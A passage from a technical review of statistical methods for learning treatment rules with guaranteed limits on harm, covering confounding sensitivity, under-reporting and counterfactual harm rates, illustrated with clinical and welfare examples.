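| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 91 |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | 736 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 23,578 |

The weights grow much more slowly if the new rule resembles existing practice. When patients already had a 90% chance of receiving the recommended treatment at each step, the weight after ten steps is only 2.9. Certifying a small change to current care is therefore far more realistic than certifying a new ten-step plan. Liu and colleagues' acute-risk assumption also helps where it holds, because earlier treatments then don't have to match the recommended ones.

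### Testing several cut-offs together

Many clinical rules compare a score with a cut-off, for example by treating everyone whose HbA1c is 9.0% or more. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) look for a cut-off that gives a better average outcome than the existing rule. Their method uses 20% of the data to choose candidate cut-offs and the other 80% to test them. They compare it with High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), a 2015 method by Thomas and two others that uses the same split but tests only one candidate.

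A choice based on a fifth of the data is unstable, so CSPI-MT sends several cut-offs to the test.

1. In the smaller part, estimate each cut-off's improvement over the baseline and its chance of passing. Select the cut-off most likely to pass.
2. Go through the cut-offs with larger estimated improvements, and add each one if all the selected cut-offs would still appear to pass a joint test.
3. In the larger part, compute lower confidence bounds that hold for all the selected cut-offs at once. If no bound is above zero, keep the baseline. Otherwise, return the passing cut-off with the largest estimated improvement in the whole dataset.

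Neighbouring cut-offs treat nearly the same patients, so their estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, and testing them together requires only a slightly larger margin between estimate and bound than testing one. With ten candidates and α = 0.10, a Bonferroni correction puts each bound 2.33 standard errors below the estimate, compared with 1.28 for a single test. CSPI-MT simulates the correlated errors to find the margin needed, which is between the two.

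The guarantee holds only in large samples. It also requires overlap, no hidden confounding, and models of the outcome and the propensity that become accurate quickly enough as the data grow.

At an error level of 0.05, CSPI-MT found a better cut-off more than twice as often as HCPI with a t-test in two simulated settings, and 50% more often in data on French job seekers. HCPI with an exact bound never found one. CSPI, a version that tests a single cut-off, had roughly similar gains over HCPI, so much of the advantage seems to come from a better estimator, which combines the weights with regression predictions to reduce noise. In the simulations, the regression had exactly the right form, which favors the method.

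In a third simulation, no cut-off was better than the baseline. Choosing the cut-off with the highest estimate led to a harmful change more than 80% of the time, while CSPI-MT stayed within its error level.

CSPI-MT handles one outcome. If that outcome is the adverse loss, the method can show that a new cut-off does not increase harm. Because the bounds hold jointly, an analyst could then choose the one with the most benefit among the cut-offs that pass.

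### Learning and testing on the same patients

*SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning; Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses all the data for both selection and testing. The user chooses a goal to maximise, such as the improvement in HbA1c, and guardrail outcomes, such as hypoglycaemia, that may worsen by at most a chosen percentage relative to the existing rule.

SNPL chooses a rule and tests it on the same patients. To keep the test valid, it makes the choice depend only weakly on any one patient. The choice is ε-stable if replacing one patient's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing anyone's data.

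For each candidate rule, SNPL computes a lower confidence bound for every guardrail and takes the worst one. It adds random noise and keeps the candidate if the result exceeds a threshold that is itself noisy. Once it has kept a set number of candidates, it tests them jointly on the same data at a stricter error level:

α′ = (α − δ) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/δ)/2) )

Here n is the number of patients, and the method picks the δ that maximizes α′. With ε = 0.1/√n, as in the experiments, an error level of 0.10 drops only slightly, to about 0.081. With ε = 0.5/√n, it drops to about 0.035. Among the rules that pass, SNPL returns the one with the best estimated goal. If none passes, it keeps the existing rule.

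One version of the guarantee holds exactly at any sample size if the propensities are known and the outcomes are bounded. Another holds only in large samples but finds acceptable rules more often. The proof of the large-sample version appears to have a gap, because it bounds how far one patient's record can move a confidence bound but does not account for that record's effect on the regressions used for other patients. The exact version uses no regressions, so this gap does not arise there.

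The main test used a randomised experiment on text messages, with 2,949 candidate rules and α = 0.10. The goal was to retain more users without raising message costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 people, the exact version of SNPL found an acceptable rule 99% of the time, compared with at most 34% for data splitting or a Bonferroni correction. The large-sample version's advantage was greatest with 1,000 people, where it succeeded about 50% more often than the next best method. SNPL never returned a rule that broke a guardrail.

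These results make splitting look worse than it would in a typical trial. SNPL needs a fixed list of candidate rules. Cho and colleagues built theirs from most of the experiment's 1.2 million observations, leaving 13,000 for selection and testing. A trial with 1,000 patients doesn't have that extra data, so its list would have to come from an earlier study or from simple cut-offs written down in advance.

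Splitting also works better than SNPL when effects are easy to detect. In a simulation with 2,500 candidates, SNPL found a rule in 20% of runs. Splitting found one in 51% of runs, using a quarter of the data for learning, and the Bonferroni correction found one in 54%.

In samples of 500 people or fewer, up to 44% of the rules that one large-sample splitting method returned were bad. This alone does not contradict an error level of α = 0.10, because α does not limit the share of bad rules among those returned.

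### Limiting a posterior risk

Bayesian methods assess the particular rule that the data produced. *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2025) compares a new rule with an existing one within each group of people who share the same covariates. It defines risk as the share of the population in groups that do worse, on average, under the new rule. Because the true share is unknown, the method limits its posterior expectation. This is the share's average over the treatment effects that remain plausible, given the data and a prior, which describes beliefs about the effects before seeing the data.

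Let b(x) be the expected gain from changing the treatment of patients with covariates x, and r(x) the posterior probability that the change makes them worse off on average. Jia and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to maximising the sum of b(x) over the patients whose treatment changes, while keeping the sum of r(x) over those same patients, divided by the size of the whole population, below a limit. With two treatments and no restriction on the shape of the rule, this is Wang, Fu and Zeng's benefit-risk problem with the probability of harm in place of the added risk.

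In one of the paper's examples, the existing rule treats nobody. The effect of treatment has a posterior mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 in one group, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.32 in another, so the probabilities of harm are 16% and 0.1%. If the groups are equally large, treating everyone has an expected risk of 0.08. A limit of 0.05 restricts treatment to the second group and cuts the average expected benefit from 5.5 to 0.5. This loss is large because the risk measure depends only on the chance of harm, not on the size of the harm or benefit.

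A certificate's probability describes how often the guarantee would hold across repeated datasets drawn from the same true data distribution. A posterior probability is instead calculated from the one observed dataset, averaging over the distributions that could have produced it. A clinician can use it to judge how likely this particular rule is to do harm, but only if the prior and the model are sound.

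For example, suppose a treatment worsens the outcome by 0.1, but the prior is centered on an improvement of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the study's standard error is 0.2, the posterior probability of harm is below 5% in about 97% of datasets, so a rule that caps this probability at 5% would nearly always permit the harmful treatment. More data would eventually outweigh the prior.

The limit also applies to an expected share, so a value of 0.05 could mean that 5% of patients are certain to belong to a harmed group or that there is a 5% chance that all of them do.

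In simulations with 50 to 500 observations, tighter limits reduced the true risk. When data were scarce or noisy, a limit of about 0.05 also improved the average outcome, because it kept the rule from fitting noise. The method can work without overlap, for instance if every doctor has followed the same guideline, but it must then rely on the prior to predict what would have happened under other treatments. In simulations of this case, priors that assumed smoother effects extrapolated further and led to higher true risk.

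Jia and colleagues used the method to revise a scoring system with which the US military rated the security of regions in the Vietnam War. Without a limit, the revised system raised the score of every region rated 2 or 3 out of 5. With a limit of 0.01, it raised the scores of 13.8% of the regions rated 2 and 1.4% of those rated 3. Jia and colleagues have not applied the method to medicine.

### Meeting the limit or getting the most benefit

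Every method here gives up some benefit for safety, and a theorem in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) shows why this is unavoidable. The paper studies welfare programmes that must stay within a budget when the cost of each participant is uncertain. This cost plays the same role as the adverse loss. Ideally, as the data grow, a method would almost never exceed the budget and would almost always come close to the best affordable benefit. Sun proves that no method can do both uniformly, meaning with the same sample size for every population in a reasonably broad class.

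Suppose that rule A cures 70% of patients with an adverse loss of exactly 0.100, the limit, and that the next best permitted rule cures only 60%. A second population is identical except that A has a loss of 0.101. In a trial of 1,000 patients with equal allocation, the standard error of the estimated loss is about 0.014, so the two populations produce almost indistinguishable data. A method that chooses A in 90% of trials in the first population will choose it nearly as often in the second, where A exceeds the limit. A larger trial can distinguish these two populations, but for any trial size there is another population in which A exceeds the limit by too little to detect. If the best rule is strictly below the limit, a method with enough data can choose it reliably and still keep the guarantee.

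Sun compares three methods in simulations based on 10,135 people from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which allocated eligibility for public health insurance by lottery. Each method sets income thresholds by number of children, and the budget is the cost of the existing thresholds. The first method requires only that the estimated cost be within the budget. The "mistake-controlling" method requires the estimate to be below the budget by a safety margin, with an error level of 5%. The "trade-off" method allows overspending but penalizes it at a fixed rate.

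| Method | Runs over budget | Benefit lost | Average cost relative to budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost only | 35.4% | 6% | −$3 |
| Mistake-controlling | 8.0% | 60% | −$57 |
| Trade-off | 79.6% | −2% | +$105 |

(For the first method, the paper's text gives 19.4% instead of 35.4%.) The safety margin removes more than half the achievable benefit, partly because it must cover errors for every possible set of thresholds at once. Even with this margin, the method exceeds the budget in 8% of 500 runs, which is too far above 5% to be chance. Its guarantee holds only in large samples, and 10,000 people were apparently not enough.

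In *Estimation of Subsidiary Performance Metrics under Optimal Policies*, Li, Nassif and Luedtke avoid the conflict by not imposing a limit. They maximise the main outcome alone and give a confidence interval for side effects under the best rule. This is hard because two rules with almost the same benefit can have very different side effects. For example, chemotherapy can make some patients ill without helping their cancer, so treating them barely changes the benefit but adds side effects. They therefore first find a set of rules that probably contains the best one, then compute an interval that covers the side effects of every rule in the set. A wide interval indicates that maximising benefit leaves the harm largely undetermined.

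The table compares the methods that impose a limit. All of them assume that there is no hidden confounding.

| Method | Guarantee | Main requirements | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sequence of tests | Harm exceeds τ with probability at most α; exact with a suitable bound | Held-out patients, known propensities, bounded loss | Abstains or uses a known safe treatment |
| Seldonian algorithm | Unwanted behaviour with probability at most α; exact or large-sample, depending on the bound | A definition of the behaviour, separate test data | "No Solution Found" |
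| CSPI-MT | Worse than the baseline on one outcome with probability at most α, in large samples | A score with cut-offs, accurate models, a 20/80 split | Keeps the baseline |
| SNPL | Any guardrail broken with probability at most α; exact and large-sample versions | A fixed list of rules, known propensities, bounded outcomes | Keeps the baseline |
| Bayesian safe policy learning | Posterior expected share of patients in harmed groups is at most the limit | A sound prior and outcome model | Keeps the existing rule |
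| Sun's mistake-controlling method | Over budget with probability at most α, in large samples | A restricted set of rules, estimates that are close to normal | Treats nobody |

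## Hidden confounding and unrepresentative trials

A certificate can be statistically correct and still be wrong about the risk to patients if a confounder went unrecorded. Suppose many patients in a hospital's records have the same covariates, but half are robust and half are frail, and the records don't show which. On lispro mix, 4% of the robust patients and 16% of the frail ones have a hypoglycaemic episode, so giving it to everyone would lead to an expected adverse loss of 0.10. Doctors gave it to two thirds of the robust patients and one third of the frail ones. Half of all patients therefore received it, and the analyst gives each of them a weight of 2. But two thirds of the treated patients were robust, so only 8% of the treated group had an episode, and the estimate is 0.08.

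This rule should fail at a tolerance of 0.09. With 100,000 held-out patients, however, it will pass almost every time, because the upper confidence bound will be about 0.082. The bound is valid for the quantity the analyst estimated, but that quantity is not the expected adverse loss, so collecting more records only makes the rule more likely to pass wrongly.

Randomisation prevents hidden confounding, but trial participants may differ from the patients later treated under the rule. Ek and Zachariah allow for both problems by assuming that the estimated odds of treatment, or of trial selection, are wrong by at most a factor of Γ, the miscalibration bound.

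### The worst-case weight

Let p(a|x) be the propensity that the analyst estimates from the records, and p(a|x,u) the true probability of treatment, which also depends on unrecorded factors u such as frailty. Ek and Zachariah use a model that Tan proposed in 2006, known as the marginal sensitivity model. It limits the ratio of the true odds against the treatment to the estimated odds:

1/Γ ≤ [ (1 − p(a|x,u)) / p(a|x,u) ] ÷ [ (1 − p(a|x)) / p(a|x) ] ≤ Γ

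With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the true odds of receiving lispro mix are 2 for robust patients and 1/2 for frail ones, while the estimated odds are 1, so Γ = 2.

The correct weight for a matching patient is 1/p(a|x,u), which is one plus the true odds against her treatment. Applying the limit gives

1/p(a|x,u) = 1 + (1 − p(a|x,u)) / p(a|x,u) ≤ 1 + Γ(1/p(a|x) − 1)

Adverse losses are never negative, so using the largest possible weight for everyone can overstate the expected loss but cannot understate it:

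H(π) ≤ E[ H · 1(A = π(X)) · (1 + Γ(1/p(A|X) − 1)) ]

The 1 in this weight represents the patient herself, whose outcome under the recommended treatment was recorded. The rest represents similar patients who received the other treatment, and confounding can affect only that part. The weight therefore rises least where most patients already received the recommended treatment.

| Propensity | Weight at Γ = 1 | Weight at Γ = 1.5 | Weight at Γ = 2 | Rise from Γ = 1 to 2 |
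|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 29.5 | 39 | 95% |

At a propensity of 0.5, going from Γ = 1 to Γ = 2 raises the estimated worst-case harm by half. In the frailty example, the estimate becomes 0.12, above the true 0.10. Only the weights in the certification procedure change, but passing is harder. In the earlier example with 1,000 held-out patients and a tolerance of 0.10, a rule can have at most 25 events and still pass at Γ = 2, down from 40.

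Giving everyone the largest weight seems too conservative, because the true weights must average 1/p among matching patients with the same covariates. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use this fact to derive a sharp bound, the tightest the assumption permits. It gives the largest weight only to the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes.

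For uncommon adverse events, the sharp bound is the same as the simple one. Patients without an event contribute nothing whatever their weight, so with Γ = 2 the two bounds agree for any yes-or-no event that affects fewer than a third of matching patients at each covariate value. The sharp bound is tighter for common outcomes, such as failure to benefit. If half of the matching patients fail to benefit, the propensity is 0.5 and Γ = 2, the simple bound is 0.75 and the sharp bound is 0.625.

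### When trial participants differ from future patients

To correct for a trial's selection of participants, the analyst needs a sample of the intended patients with their covariates, though not their outcomes. Pooling this sample with the trial makes it possible to estimate the odds that someone with covariates x comes from the intended population and not from the trial. The worst-case weight for a matching participant is then

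Γ · [ p(intended|x) / p(trial|x) ] · [ p(trial) / p(intended) ] · 1/p(a|x)

The two bracketed ratios together measure how much more common such a person is among the intended patients than in the trial. The last factor is the usual inverse propensity, which is known because the trial randomised treatment.

Suppose three quarters of a trial's participants are under 65, compared with half of a clinic's patients. Matching the trial to the clinic requires a weight of 2 for each older participant and 2/3 for each younger one. If the rule causes an adverse event in 4% of younger and 12% of older patients, the average rate is 6% in the trial and 8% in the clinic. A certificate that the rate is at most 7% could therefore be correct for the trial but wrong for the clinic.

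Γ here accounts for unrecorded reasons for joining a trial, such as motivation or general health. It multiplies the whole weight, because a participant's own outcome is not an outcome in the intended population. In the clinic, Γ = 1.5 raises the worst case by half, from 8% to 12%. For hospital records with a propensity of 0.5, the same Γ raises it by only a quarter.

*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends fixed-sequence testing to a changed population without using Γ. The method weights each calibration loss by how common its covariates are in the new population. Because weighted losses can take values other than 0 and 1, it uses the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. An older approach discards cases at random until the sample resembles the new population, but on average it keeps only one case in B, where B is the largest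 weight. In the example B = 2, so it would discard half the trial on average. In experiments on fraud detection and image classification, weighting was consistently less conservative than discarding.

Both approaches assume that people with the same covariates have the same risk in both populations. This assumption can fail even when the patients are alike, for instance if clinic staff adjust insulin doses less carefully than trial staff did.

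An earlier paper, *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data* (Ek and Zachariah, 2023), bounded the loss of a single future patient instead of the average loss. In a simulation with an unrecorded selection factor, patients' losses exceeded the bound more often than stated at Γ = 1, but not at Γ = 2. No value of Γ helps with patients whom the trial excluded altogether. For example, DURABLE enrolled nobody over 80, so reweighting its participants provides no information about that age group.

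### Choosing Γ by leaving out covariates

Γ describes factors that nobody recorded, so analysts cannot estimate it from the data. They usually gauge it by benchmarking, which treats a recorded covariate as if it were missing. The analyst estimates each person's propensity with all covariates and again without one of them, converts both estimates to odds, and divides the first by the second. The ratios indicate how large Γ would have to be if that covariate had been the hidden one.

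In the STAR class-size data, Ek and Zachariah first checked that a logistic regression predicted the treatment odds well in five bins. Judging by the two most influential covariates, they then put Γ between 1.5 and 1.7. A Γ in that range raises the worst-case harm by 25 to 35% at a propensity of 0.5. Their earlier study, on seafood and blood mercury, benchmarked trial selection in the same way. Leaving out age, income or education changed the selection odds by less than a factor of 2, so they used a range of 1.5 to 2.

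STAR is useful for demonstrating the arithmetic, but it shows little about how doctors choose treatments. Because STAR was randomised, covariates should hardly predict class size. The ratios may reflect chance, the exclusion of pupils without test scores, or the use of later covariates such as days absent.

Benchmarking cannot prove that Γ is large enough in any dataset, because the hidden factor may be stronger than every recorded one. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks limit the actual confounder only under the strong assumption that it resembles the observed covariates. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) also cautions that benchmarks cannot rule out omitted confounders. This is a particular concern with hospital records because doctors react to how ill a patient looks, which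 may influence them more than anything in the database.

*Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) adds that analysts often don't justify which covariates they leave out and rarely account for the uncertainty in the benchmark. Leaving out one covariate at a time can also mislead when several are similar. For example, removing systolic blood pressure may barely change the odds if diastolic pressure remains, although removing both would change them a lot. McClean and colleagues propose leaving out groups of covariates and limiting hidden confounding directly to a multiple of measured confounding, though the user still has to choose the multiple.

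In one simulation, Ek and Zachariah call a limit of Γ = 2 credible because it covers more than 95% of the ratios, but their guarantee requires the limit to hold for essentially everyone. The few people outside that limit could include many of those who are harmed.

A randomised trial of the same treatment can show that a chosen Γ is too small. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, look for the smallest Γ at which the range of effects allowed by an observational study is compatible with the trial. This gives a lower bound on the true Γ. They tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, where observational data suggested that hormone therapy protects against heart disease and stroke but the trial indicated the opposite.

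For coronary heart disease, Γ = 1.16 was enough to explain away the observational result, and the lower bound on Γ was 1.22. The main hidden factor was how long women had been taking hormones. Among women who had not used them before, the lower bound fell to 1.01, just under the 1.02 needed to explain away the result in that group. A modest Γ can therefore reverse a conclusion. But a certificate needs an upper bound on Γ, which the method cannot supply. It also cannot detect confounding that cancels out on average or confounding among patients unlike those in the trial.

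### What happens when Γ is too small

Ek and Zachariah tested the certificate on simulated patients with a hidden risk factor. As in their main example, patients are aged 30 to 80 and the risk is the share of treated patients who do not recover. With treatment, the chance of not recovering rises from 0% at age 30 to 100% at age 80 for half the patients, but only to 10% for the other half. Doctors halve the odds of treatment for the first group and double them for the second, so the true Γ is 2. The learning method has no data on which group a patient belongs to.

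Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the limit failed when the method assumed Γ = 1 and held when it assumed Γ = 2. The formulas show why, if we ignore sampling error. If everyone received treatment, 27.5% of patients would not recover. The weighted estimate is 19.7% at Γ = 1 and 30.3% at Γ = 2. The table shows the results for a tolerance of 20% with unlimited data.

| Assumption | Who gets treatment | Treated patients who do not recover | All patients who do not recover |
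|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | Everyone | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Γ = 2 | Up to about age 63 | 18% | 39% |
| Hidden factor's effects known | Up to about age 66 | 20% | 36% |

Most of the increase in non-recovery comes from enforcing the limit at all, and about 3 percentage points come from not knowing the hidden factor's effects. With real sample sizes, the confidence bound would lower the age cut-off further. The results were similar in a second simulation, in which the hidden factor affected who joined a randomised trial. When there was no confounding but the method assumed Γ = 2, adverse outcomes stayed well below the limit.

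These experiments confirm that the weights work when the user knows the right Γ. They don't test whether a user could find it.

### Other methods for confounded data

Most other work on this problem protects the main outcome and sets no limit on a second one. Hess and colleagues minimise the sharp worst-case bound on a single outcome, which could be an adverse loss. In their simulations, when the true Γ was 2, ignoring confounding worked slightly better than their method, improving on random treatment by 1.31 compared with 1.12. When the true Γ was 8, their method improved on random treatment by 0.66, compared with only 0.07 when confounding was ignored.

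Hess and colleagues also created confounding in data from the International Stroke Trial. They removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted the pressure readings. If about half of the patients in each arm had above-average pressure, removing these patients changes the odds of any of the four treatments by at most a factor of about 2. Yet the method produced its best rule at Γ = 24. The Γ that gives the best average outcome can be far from the true one, so good performance at some Γ does not justify using that value in a harm certificate.

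Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, distinguish between maximising the worst-case outcome and maximising the worst-case improvement over no treatment. These goals can lead to different rules once Γ exceeds 1. In data from a US job-training programme, a method that ignored confounding recommended training for nearly everyone, while theirs became more selective as Γ grew. Because eligibility for the programme was random, they could also bound its effect separately. They chose the smallest Γ at which the worst case was no more optimistic than these bounds. Their guarantees hold only in large samples.

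A limit on excess harm relative to control faces a similar complication, because the losses in both arms are uncertain. Suppose the weighted loss estimates are 0.08 for a rule that treats everyone and 0.05 for control, with propensities of 0.5. At Γ = 2, the rule's loss could be as high as 0.12 and the control loss as low as 0.0375. The worst-case excess is therefore 0.0825, nearly three times the estimated excess of 0.03, whereas the rule's worst-case total loss is only 50% above its estimate.

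Without Γ, the bounds are very wide. If half the patients received the recommended treatment and 8% of that half had an event, the expected loss could be as high as 0.54, because everyone who received the other treatment might have had an event under the recommended one. *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability* (Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) narrows such bounds by combining records with trials that measured only some of the covariates. In one constructed example, the true probability of a particular combination of covariates and a good outcome under treatment is 0.81. The lower bound on this probability is 0.405 from records alone and 0.765 after adding a trial that measured one of the two covariates.

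The aim is a rule that does at least as well as current practice. This benchmark is convenient because the average outcome of current practice is on record, no matter how confounded the doctors' choices were.

### Estimated propensities and rarely used treatments

Propensities must be estimated from hospital records, so an exact guarantee becomes approximate unless Γ also covers the estimation error. For example, Jin and Egami's method, which controls a different kind of harm, has an exact guarantee for any sample size when the propensities are known. When they are estimated, the excess harm disappears only as the data grow and either the propensity model or the outcome models become accurate.

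A Γ above 1 can account for errors in the propensity model as well as hidden factors, but it has to cover their combined effect. When the propensity is near 0 or 1, even a small error changes the odds a lot. Estimating a propensity of 0.50 as 0.55 changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, but estimating 0.05 as 0.10 changes them by a factor of 2.1, which already exceeds Γ = 2. The choice of model therefore matters. In one of Ek and Zachariah's trial-selection simulations, a logistic model estimated the odds badly, while a flexible model based on decision trees was close.

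Hidden confounding matters most for the kinds of patients who rarely received the recommended treatment, because Γ = 2 nearly doubles their already large weights. Analysts sometimes cap such weights to stabilise an estimate, but capping them in a harm limit understates the harm. Capping a weight of 20 at 10 halves the contribution of each harmed patient with that weight.

It is safer to restrict the permitted rules so that these patients keep their usual treatment. If 95% of similar patients already receive it, the weight is only 1.11 at Γ = 2. Removing such patients from the data also avoids large weights, but the certificate then no longer covers them, so the clinic must not apply the rule to them.

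### Missing, late and under-reported adverse events

No value of Γ can correct for events missing from the data, because a loss recorded as zero stays zero at any weight. The earlier rule, with 40 events among 1,000 held-out patients, passed a tolerance of 0.10 with an estimate of 0.08 and an upper bound of 0.098. If only 70% of events were recorded, the corrected estimate is 0.08/0.7 = 0.114 and the corrected upper bound is 0.14, so the rule should not have passed. To certify a tolerance of 0.10 for all events, the analyst has to show that the rate of recorded events is below 0.07, which allows 27 recorded events instead of 40.

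This correction is valid if at least 70% of events are recorded for every kind of patient under either treatment. If recording differs between treatments, the search can favour the wrong rule. For example, a rule with a true loss of 0.10 and 60% of its events recorded appears to have a loss of 0.06. A safer rule, with a true loss of 0.08 and 90% of its events recorded, looks worse because its loss appears to be 0.072. This could easily happen with hypoglycaemia, since patients who measure their blood sugar less often will find fewer low readings.

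The effects of hidden confounding and under-reporting multiply. If 70% of adverse outcomes are recorded and Γ = 2 at a propensity of 0.5, an estimate of 0.08 becomes a worst case of 0.17.

Events that occur after follow-up ends cause the same error. A certificate based on 24 weeks of data limits the loss only over those 24 weeks, so clinicians should choose a period long enough for the harm to appear.

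When an outcome is missing, the cautious approach is to count it as an event, but this is practical only when few outcomes are missing. Ek and Zachariah excluded 153 patients, less than 1% of those otherwise eligible, from the stroke trial because their outcomes were missing or unknown. Counting them all as deaths would hardly change the results. The DURABLE reanalysis left out nearly a third of the patients. Counting most of them as harmed would make any reasonable tolerance impossible to meet, so a certificate from those data depends on the assumption that the excluded patients resembled the rest.

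Treatment records can also be incomplete. Sundberg, Ghani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing* that this can bias estimates and lead to worse rules. They offer corrections for cases where the recorded data sufficiently explain which treatments are missing.

### Groups with above-average risk

Even with perfect data, a rule can meet a limit on average loss while some groups face high risk. Ek and Zachariah recommend separate limits for each group, which also protect against some changes in the population. If the expected loss is below 0.10 for patients under 65 and for those over 65, it is below 0.10 for any mixture of the two, as long as the risk within each group stays the same. A clinic with many older patients could then use the rule without estimating selection odds for age.

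Separate limits for each group need more data than a single limit for the whole population. Suppose the 1,000 held-out patients form five equal groups, again with equal randomisation, a tolerance of 0.10 and α = 0.10. To meet its limit, each group of 200 can have at most 5 events among matching patients, which is an estimated loss of 0.05. A single limit for the whole population would allow an estimated loss of up to 0.08.

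If the analyst certifies the rule only when every group passes, each test can use the full α, because a bad rule would be certified only if a group that exceeds the limit falsely passed. Almeida and colleagues describe the equivalent approach for several kinds of risk, judging a rule by its least convincing test. If the clinic instead wants to use the rule in whichever groups pass, with at most a 10% chance of any mistake, a Bonferroni correction lowers the maximum to 3 events per group.

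## Limiting the share of patients made worse off by treatment

Even separate limits for each group apply to averages, so they can hold while treatment harms some individuals. Suppose 10% of patients would have an adverse event on the control treatment and 10% would have one on a new treatment. Both treatments then satisfy a limit of 0.10 on the expected adverse loss. Switching everyone to the new treatment harms nobody if the same patients would have the event on either treatment, but if no patient would have it on both, the switch harms 10% of patients and spares another 10%.

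The counterfactual harm rate is the share of patients who do worse under a rule than they would have done on control. Most papers define it for a single yes-or-no outcome such as recovery. If y(1) and y(0) equal 1 when a patient would recover on treatment and on control, then

harm rate of π = P( π(X) = 1, y(1) = 0, y(0) = 1 )

A patient counts as harmed if the rule treats her and she does not recover, although she would have recovered on control.

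### Why a trial cannot measure it

Suppose that in a perfect trial of unlimited size, 70% of patients recover on treatment and 50% on control. Three very different populations would give these results.

| Patients who would recover | No harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On either treatment | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Only on treatment | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Only on control (harmed) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
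| On neither | 30% | 15% | 0% |

The harm rate cannot exceed 30%, because only 30% of patients fail to recover on treatment. The trial cannot narrow the range further, since each patient receives only one of the two treatments.

Kallus, in *What’s the Harm?* (2022), proves that data determine the harm rate only in degenerate cases, where the covariates predict the outcome of at least one treatment with certainty. In all other cases the data give a range. Write m₁(x) and m₀(x) for the chances of recovery on treatment and on control among patients with covariates x. The harm rate of treating everyone then lies between

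E[ max( m₀(X) − m₁(X), 0 ) ] and E[ min( m₀(X), 1 − m₁(X) ) ]

These bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is compatible with the data. Covariates can narrow the range in two ways, as these examples with groups of equal size show.

| Group | Recovery on treatment | Recovery on control | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 95% | 85% | 0% | 5% |
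| Severe illness | 45% | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| **Both** | 70% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Under 65 | 95% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| 65 or over | 45% | 65% | 20% | 55% |
| **Both** | 70% | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Severity predicts recovery on either treatment, so accounting for it lowers the upper bound on the harm rate from 30% to 10%. Accounting for age leaves the upper bound at 30% but shows that one group does worse on treatment, so treating everyone must harm at least 10% of all patients. A rule that treats only patients under 65 has a harm rate of at most 2.5%. Its lower bound is zero, as it is for any rule that treats only where treatment helps on average, so data can never prove that such a rule harms anyone.

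Kallus applied the bounds to an experiment with unemployed people in France, counting someone as harmed if a change of programme kept them from finding a job within six months. Without covariates, the data were compatible with no harm from replacing private job counselling with public counselling. With covariates, the lower bound and its confidence limit were both above zero, so the change must have harmed some people even though its average effect was slightly positive. The upper bounds stayed above 20% because the covariates predicted employment poorly.

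### Learning a rule under a harm-rate limit

*Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for learning rules that maximise benefit while keeping an upper bound on the harm rate below a limit. According to Jin and Egami, the method assumes that a patient's two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated, given her covariates. This is often plausible, since robust patients tend to do better on any treatment. In the 70% and 50% example, the assumption halves the highest possible harm rate, from 30% to 15%.

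Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, derive the best rule for the case where the harm rate at each x is known. It is the benefit-risk ratio rule again, with the probability of harm in place of the added risk and β in place of λ. The rule treats patients with covariates x when

average gain at x > β · harm rate at x

The average gain is the share of patients helped minus the share harmed, so the rule treats when treatment helps more than 1 + β patients for each one it harms.

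Since the harm rate is in fact unknown, Wu and colleagues suggest three substitutes.

- **Pessimistic.** Use Kallus's upper bound for every patient.
- **Conservative.** Use the same bound, but cap it at its 90th or 95th percentile across patients.
- **Expert knowledge.** Ask clinicians for the lowest plausible correlation ρ between the two potential outcomes, then compute the harm rate as m₀(1 − m₁) − ρ√( m₀(1 − m₀)m₁(1 − m₁) ). In the 70% and 50% example, ρ = 0.1 gives 12.7%.

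Despite its name, the conservative version is less cautious than the pessimistic one. It does not guarantee that the true harm rate stays below the limit with 90% or 95% probability, although Wu and colleagues state that it does. For example, if the upper bound is 2% for 95% of patients and 50% for the rest, capping it at the 95th percentile makes treating everyone appear to meet a 2% limit, although the harm rate could be 4.4%.

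In simulations with 1,000 patients and a limit of 0.05, the methods cut the harm rate from 0.15 to about 0.05 but also lowered the share of good outcomes from 0.56 to 0.52. When the experts assumed that ρ was at least 0.1 but it was actually 0, the harm rate slightly exceeded the limit.

Wu and colleagues also analysed records of 5,735 critically ill patients. Within 24 hours of admission, doctors had given 2,184 of them (38%) right heart catheterisation, which measures pressures inside the heart. The outcome was survival beyond 30 days. A rule with no harm limit recommended the procedure for 75% of patients. Such a high share is surprising because a well-known 1996 study of the same data had raised concerns that the procedure might harm patients.

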